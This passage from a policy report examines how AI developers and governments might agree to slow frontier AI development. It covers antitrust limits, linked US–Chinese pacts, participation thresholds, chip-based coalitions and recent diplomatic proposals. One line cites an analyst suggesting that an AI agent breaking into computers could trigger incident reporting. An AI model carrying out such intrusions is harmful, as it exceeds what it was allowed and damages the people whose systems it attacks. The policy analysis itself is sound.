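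Mondaq recommends that companies define any collaboration narrowly, limit what they tell each other, check whether it shuts anyone out, and keep making their own decisions. A threshold agreement can follow the first three recommendations. Developers could report their training plans to an auditor instead of to their rivals, and newcomers could join on the founders' terms. Keeping decisions independent is much harder, because the threshold is meant to let each developer rely on what the others will do.

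Benefits reserved for members also carry legal risk. In 1941 the Supreme Court ruled against a guild of dress designers that refused to supply shops selling copies of its members' designs. Refusing to deal with outsiders could create a tipping point among the six developers, but it would risk the same result and add a second violation to the first. Benefits from a government avoid this risk, because a government that buys only from members is choosing its own suppliers.

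The drafters could divide the agreement in two. Incident reporting, common tests and outside evaluation could start as soon as enough developers had signed. The limits on pace would also need an act of Congress permitting them. Merging companies similarly sign contracts that take effect only after the authorities have cleared them. Requiring the act would greatly reduce the risk of signing early, although a plaintiff could still object to the text. It would also give Congress a veto over the slowdown. A business review letter would be quicker to get than a law, but it wouldn't stop the subscribers who are already suing.

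## Whether the agreement can cross borders

An act of Congress could let American developers slow down together, but it would neither permit nor oblige a Chinese developer to join them. An agreement that covered both countries could take one of three forms:

1. One contract: developers in several countries sign the same text.
2. Linked national pacts: American developers sign one text and Chinese developers another, and neither binds anybody until both have enough signatures.
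3. A treaty: states join, and each makes the developers on its territory comply.

Companies could sign a contract or a pair of pacts fairly quickly, but each can commit only itself. If an army or an intelligence agency trains its own models, only its government can promise to stop. A treaty can also cover developers that would never sign voluntarily. It takes longer, at least in the United States, where a treaty needs approval from two-thirds of the Senate. Congress would probably also have to pass a law before the government could halt a private training run.

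### What a Chinese developer can promise by itself

In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, signed the safety commitments of the Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance, an industry body with close ties to the government. They promised to set up safety teams, test their models for risks, protect their data and be more open about their systems. In July 2025, the state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI, a Beijing safety organisation, published a framework with capability thresholds. Its "yellow lines" give early warning, and its "red lines" mark risks that no developer should accept. Both texts resemble what Western companies have promised, but neither has a participation threshold or limits the pace of development.

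A Chinese developer could probably also delay a release on its own authority, but it has much less freedom to let foreigners check its work. Under the Data Security Law of 2021, a company needs official approval before it gives data stored in China to a foreign court or law enforcement agency, and other rules restrict the export of data that the state considers important. China's competition law explicitly bans rivals from agreeing to restrict the development of new technology or products, although it makes exceptions for agreements in the public interest. A developer that signed a pacing contract without asking the government would be taking a serious risk.

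American regulators had a similar problem with company accounts. For years, the Chinese government did not let US inspectors examine the auditors of Chinese companies listed in New York. In 2020 Congress threatened to remove any company from American exchanges if inspectors couldn't check its auditor for three years in a row. The two governments reached a deal in August 2022, and that December the inspectors, who had worked in Hong Kong rather than on the mainland, reported full access for the first time.

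So Beijing can allow foreign inspection when its companies have enough to lose, but the government makes that decision, not the companies. Training methods are also far more sensitive than audit papers, and US export rules might stop an American developer from showing its methods to a Chinese inspector. Without help from both governments, a single contract could therefore cover little more than duties that anyone can check from outside, such as delaying a release.

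### Two pacts that wait for each other

Linked national pacts would let each country's developers report to an auditor at home. No government would have to license a foreign inspector, and each could give its own developers whatever permission its competition law requires.

If two countries' pacts each take effect only once the other is in force, neither ever will. Each should instead depend on the other having enough signatures, with the duties in both starting on the same date. A third country could hold the signed texts and announce when both pacts have enough signatures.

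Rival powers have before joined a treaty that took effect only once enough countries had ratified it. The nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 needed ratification by the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain and 40 other states. The Americans and the Soviets both delivered their ratifications on 5 March 1970, and the treaty took effect that day. France and China, which already had nuclear weapons, didn't join until 1992.

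The weak point of linked pacts is that each side must trust the other's auditor. American members would have to accept a Chinese auditor's verdict on Chinese developers, and vice versa. The auditors could exchange a few facts that reveal little about how anyone trains a model, such as the number of chips at each large site and how much electricity it uses. Satellites can partly confirm those facts, as they did for missile silos during the Cold War, but they can't show what a data centre is computing.

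### Five developers, including one from each country

Suppose four of the six developers in the example are American and two are Chinese. If any four signatures were enough, the Americans could start the agreement by themselves. The table shows the combined results for each country's developers.

| Who follows the rules | Four American developers, total | Two Chinese developers, total |
|---|---|---|
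| Nobody | 0 | 0 |
| All four American | 8 | 24 |
| All four American, one Chinese | 20 | 20 |
| Three American, both Chinese | 30 | 10 |
| All six | 32 | 16 |

If the Americans will slow down anyway, Beijing does best by keeping both of its developers out, which gives them a total of 24. But if the agreement needs five developers, including at least one from each country, everyone gets 0 when Beijing refuses. Letting one Chinese developer join would raise the Chinese total to 20.

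That threshold reassures both sides, because no developer in either country has to slow down while every developer in the other races. It also gives each government a veto, because either can forbid all its developers to sign. A government can use its veto to ask for concessions, as Russia did over the Kyoto Protocol, and Beijing would probably ask first for concessions on chips. Beijing might also refuse to join, doubting that Washington would hold to the threshold, since the American developers would still gain 8 by going ahead without China.

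The nationality rule is redundant at first, because any five of these six developers include at least one Chinese and three American ones. But if another American company reached the frontier, five American companies could start the agreement alone without the rule. The suspension clause needs the same rule, so that losing every Chinese member also suspends the duties. Otherwise, with a threshold of four, the four American members of a six-member agreement would still be bound after both Chinese members left.

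The United States may not accept an agreement that only one of China's two developers has joined. If China keeps the other out, that company saves 10 and the two together lose 6 in benefits, so their total is 20 instead of 16. China could then send chips and researchers to the company outside the agreement. The United States has less reason to try this, because keeping one of its four developers out would save 10 but lose 12. These sums leave out public safety, which a government ought to care about more than its developers' profits. Still, American negotiators would probably insist that both Chinese developers join. Either one could then block the agreement by refusing, although the Chinese government could put heavy pressure on it to sign.

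A threshold set as a share of compute might not require both American and Chinese developers to sign. The research group Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that the United States had about 75% of the capacity in the large AI clusters it could identify, and China about 15%. On those figures, American developers could meet a two-thirds threshold alone, and Chinese developers could block the agreement only if the threshold was above 85%. Naming the two countries is simpler, provided that the text defines which developers belong to each, since a company founded in Beijing can move its headquarters to Singapore and rent its chips in Malaysia.

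### Starting from the chip supply

Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute propose a treaty led by the United States and China. It would ban training runs above 10<sup>24</sup> operations. Runs between 10<sup>22</sup> and 10<sup>24</sup> would need approval and monitoring, and smaller runs would need neither. The ban is strict, since DeepSeek's R1 model of January 2025 took about four times as many operations as the treaty would allow. Members would also outlaw research that brings superintelligence closer or makes treaty violations harder to detect.

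Most of the checking would concern chips. Police and intelligence agencies in each member country would look for existing AI chips using sales records, electricity consumption, inspections and whistleblowers. Members would then gather the chips at monitored sites and track new ones from the factory. Interviews with researchers would help enforce the limits on research.

Scher and colleagues want every country to be covered eventually. They estimate that a pause by the United States alone would gain about six months before a Chinese company caught up, and that a pause by both the United States and China would gain perhaps a couple of years before somebody else did. But they don't think a coalition has to wait for everyone. Frontier training needs thousands of specialised chips, and few companies can make them. A coalition that controlled the chips, factories and access to large data centres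 could offer members security and computing for permitted uses. It could also deny chips to outsiders and sanction those that kept trying. Scher and colleagues expect nearly all other states to join a coalition led by the United States and China, and think it could hold back the rest.

The argument is plausible for the next few years, but the two leaders don't control the whole supply chain. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips. TSMC makes most of those chips in Taiwan, and two South Korean companies make most of the special memory used with them. A coalition would need these suppliers from the start, but Taiwan can't join most treaties because most governments don't recognise it as a state.

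Smaller countries could also use that leverage against the superpowers. In 2025 Alex Amadori, Gabriel Alfour, Andrea Miotti and co-authors proposed that middle powers form a coalition without waiting for the United States or China. Its members would agree not to build superintelligence and would use trade restrictions to deter everyone else, including the superpowers, from building it. Each new member would make the restrictions hurt outsiders more, as happened with the trade limits on ozone-destroying chemicals.

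Most middle powers would give up little by signing, because they are nowhere near building superintelligence, but they would risk retaliation. ASML's machines contain American parts, and in 2023 the Dutch and Japanese governments restricted sales of chipmaking equipment to China after American pressure. A country that cut off American customers by itself would be very exposed to such pressure. A participation threshold could protect it, for example by delaying any embargo until the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea had all joined. But existing chips would keep running for years after an embargo on new ones, so it would do little to stop a developer already close to superintelligence.

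An older proposal, made in 2023 by Robert Trager and co-authors, would have an international body inspect governments instead of companies. The body would certify whether a state's rules for civilian AI met a common standard, much as the UN's aviation agency audits how states oversee their airlines. Certified states would ban imports of goods whose supply chains used AI from uncertified states, and could refuse to sell those states AI chips. A developer would show its secrets only to its own country's regulator, which might make certification easier for Beijing to accept.

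The import ban looks much harder to apply. An uncertified model might have helped design a shoe or schedule its delivery, and no customs officer could tell. Members of the Montreal Protocol dropped a similar idea as impractical. The limits on chip exports don't have this problem.

### Leakage, coercion and the fear of staying behind

A common objection to any coalition is leakage, meaning that the work moves to wherever the rules don't apply. Researchers can change countries in a week. Large clusters of chips are much harder to move or hide, so most proposals concentrate on them. This approach becomes less effective as training becomes more efficient, so members would have to keep lowering the limit on training or get better at finding chips.

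The right of two countries to stop everyone else is harder to establish. The draft by Scher and colleagues provides for sanctions and visa bans, and for disrupting the development of superintelligence if those fail. A government that had never agreed to the rules could reasonably see this as the leaders forbidding others to catch up. India made that complaint about the Non-Proliferation Treaty, refused to join, and tested a nuclear device in 1974.

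Supporters can answer that a catastrophe would spread beyond the country that caused it. The nuclear treaty also offered help with civilian nuclear power in return, and a coalition could similarly offer access to safe AI. The coalition would have a better claim to enforce its rules if outsiders got a real share of the decisions when they joined, though the first governing council would have only two members.

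Beijing says it takes AI safety seriously but has objected to measures that could stop it from catching up, according to The Straits Times' *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*. Tom's Hardware's *US and China propose hotline to de-escalate AI threats* reports a Chinese suggestion that a joint slowdown could hamper the country's developers. Amodei's essays give Beijing some reason to think so. In November he wrote that "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first", in an essay where he also called for coordination with China.

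The agreement's appeal to each country depends largely on whether it sets a speed limit or a ceiling on AI capabilities. Suppose Chinese developers are six and a half months behind American ones. If everyone goes at half speed, the Chinese developers need 13 months to reach today's American level, and the Americans will still be just as far ahead. If everyone may go at full speed up to today's American level but must stop there, the Chinese developers catch up in six and a half months. A speed limit therefore suits the United States and a ceiling suits China. Scher and colleagues, who propose a ceiling, list the loss of the American lead among its drawbacks.

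As a possible compromise, the United States could sell advanced chips to Chinese developers that joined, on condition that the chips stayed at monitored sites. Export controls would then give China a reason to join. American officials would worry that the chips might end up in military projects, or that China would take delivery and then expel the inspectors. Selling the chips in small batches would limit the damage. But chip controls were not part of the September talks, according to *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026).

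### What governments have put on the table

No existing or proposed arrangement between governments would limit the pace of AI development.

| Arrangement | Parties | Participation threshold |
|---|---|---|
| World AI Cooperation Organization | 38 founding members, including China | None stated in China's ratification decision |
| US–China incident channel | The two governments | None; it simply needs both |
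| Manchester Compact | Proposed to the G20 | None proposed so far |

China proposed the World AI Cooperation Organization in 2025. On 16 July 2026, 29 countries, including Russia, Brazil and ten African states, signed its founding agreement in Shanghai, according to The Next Web's *29 countries sign a treaty to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026). Xi Jinping announced the organisation at an AI conference there that month. Yicai's *中国率先批准《关于成立世界人工智能合作组织的协定》体现真诚意愿和坚定承诺* (2026) reports that it had 38 founding members by November and that China's foreign ministry said other countries were welcome to join.

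The ministry says the organisation focuses on practical cooperation and training for developing countries. This work is useful but has little to do with slowing frontier developers. Nearly all of those developers are in China or the United States, and the United States is not among the organisation's founders.

China was the first country to ratify the agreement establishing the World AI Cooperation Organization. Its legislature approved it on 6 November, less than four months after the signing. Beijing Daily's *全国人民代表大会常务委员会关于批准《关于成立世界人工智能合作组织的协定》的决定* (2026) reproduces the one-sentence decision. China can therefore join a treaty quickly when it wants to, though it would presumably take longer to approve one that allowed foreigners to count its chips.

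The United States and China have made a narrower agreement. At their Washington summit in September, Trump and Xi set up a regular dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and agreed to create a channel for reporting incidents, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). The next round of talks was due by November. VietNamNet's *Mỹ và Trung Quốc thiết lập đường dây nóng* notes that neither government had explained what counts as an incident or which agency would use the channel.

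Paul Triolo, a technology analyst interviewed in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, says the US and Chinese governments would each first have to make their own large AI companies report serious incidents, then agree on which incidents to pass on to each other. He suggests one trigger could be an AI agent breaking into computers in either country. Neither government could use the channel to check whether the other country's developers had slowed down. But a pacing agreement would also need companies to report to their governments, so building the channel would put one part of that agreement in place.

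The two leaders don't seem ready to go much further. Before the summit, Trump said that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China took the same position, according to Mint's *US-China set up SI Dialogue to discuss AI incidents*. Xi said that AI must always remain under human control, which is compatible with almost any pace of AI development. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a US think tank, told a panel that the summit's modest results may be close to the most the relationship allows, VOA reports. The American and Chinese companies that would have to trust each other are on bad terms too. Two weeks before the summit, three US agencies accused six Chinese firms, including DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Alibaba, of copying American models through distillation. China called the accusation groundless.

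Britain hopes to bring both countries into a broader deal. On 30 November its prime minister, Andy Burnham, proposed a "Manchester Compact" on AI for the G20, the group of large economies that Britain will chair in 2027. 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* sets out four aims: people should be able to tell when an AI system is going wrong and step in; developers should disclose risks and report incidents quickly; independent experts should be able to check how developers manage those risks; and AI should benefit the public. Britain's AI Security Institute will propose technical standards before the next G20 meeting, in Miami.

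Burnham wants leaders to sign at a summit on 27 and 28 November 2027, according to IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards*. The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* reports that he has conceded the world can't wait until then to act.

The G20 normally works by consensus, so every member has something like a veto, and its declarations are not legally binding. Trump has said that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president, according to the Associated Press article *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026). Other members could go ahead without him, as they did in November 2025, when they adopted a declaration at a Johannesburg summit that the United States boycotted. But an AI compact without the United States would leave out most frontier developers.

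Britain could instead open the text for signature early and have its duties take effect only once both the United States and China had signed. Other governments could then join without risking holding back their own developers for nothing. But this would give a formal veto to Trump, who will still be in office when the leaders meet in Manchester.
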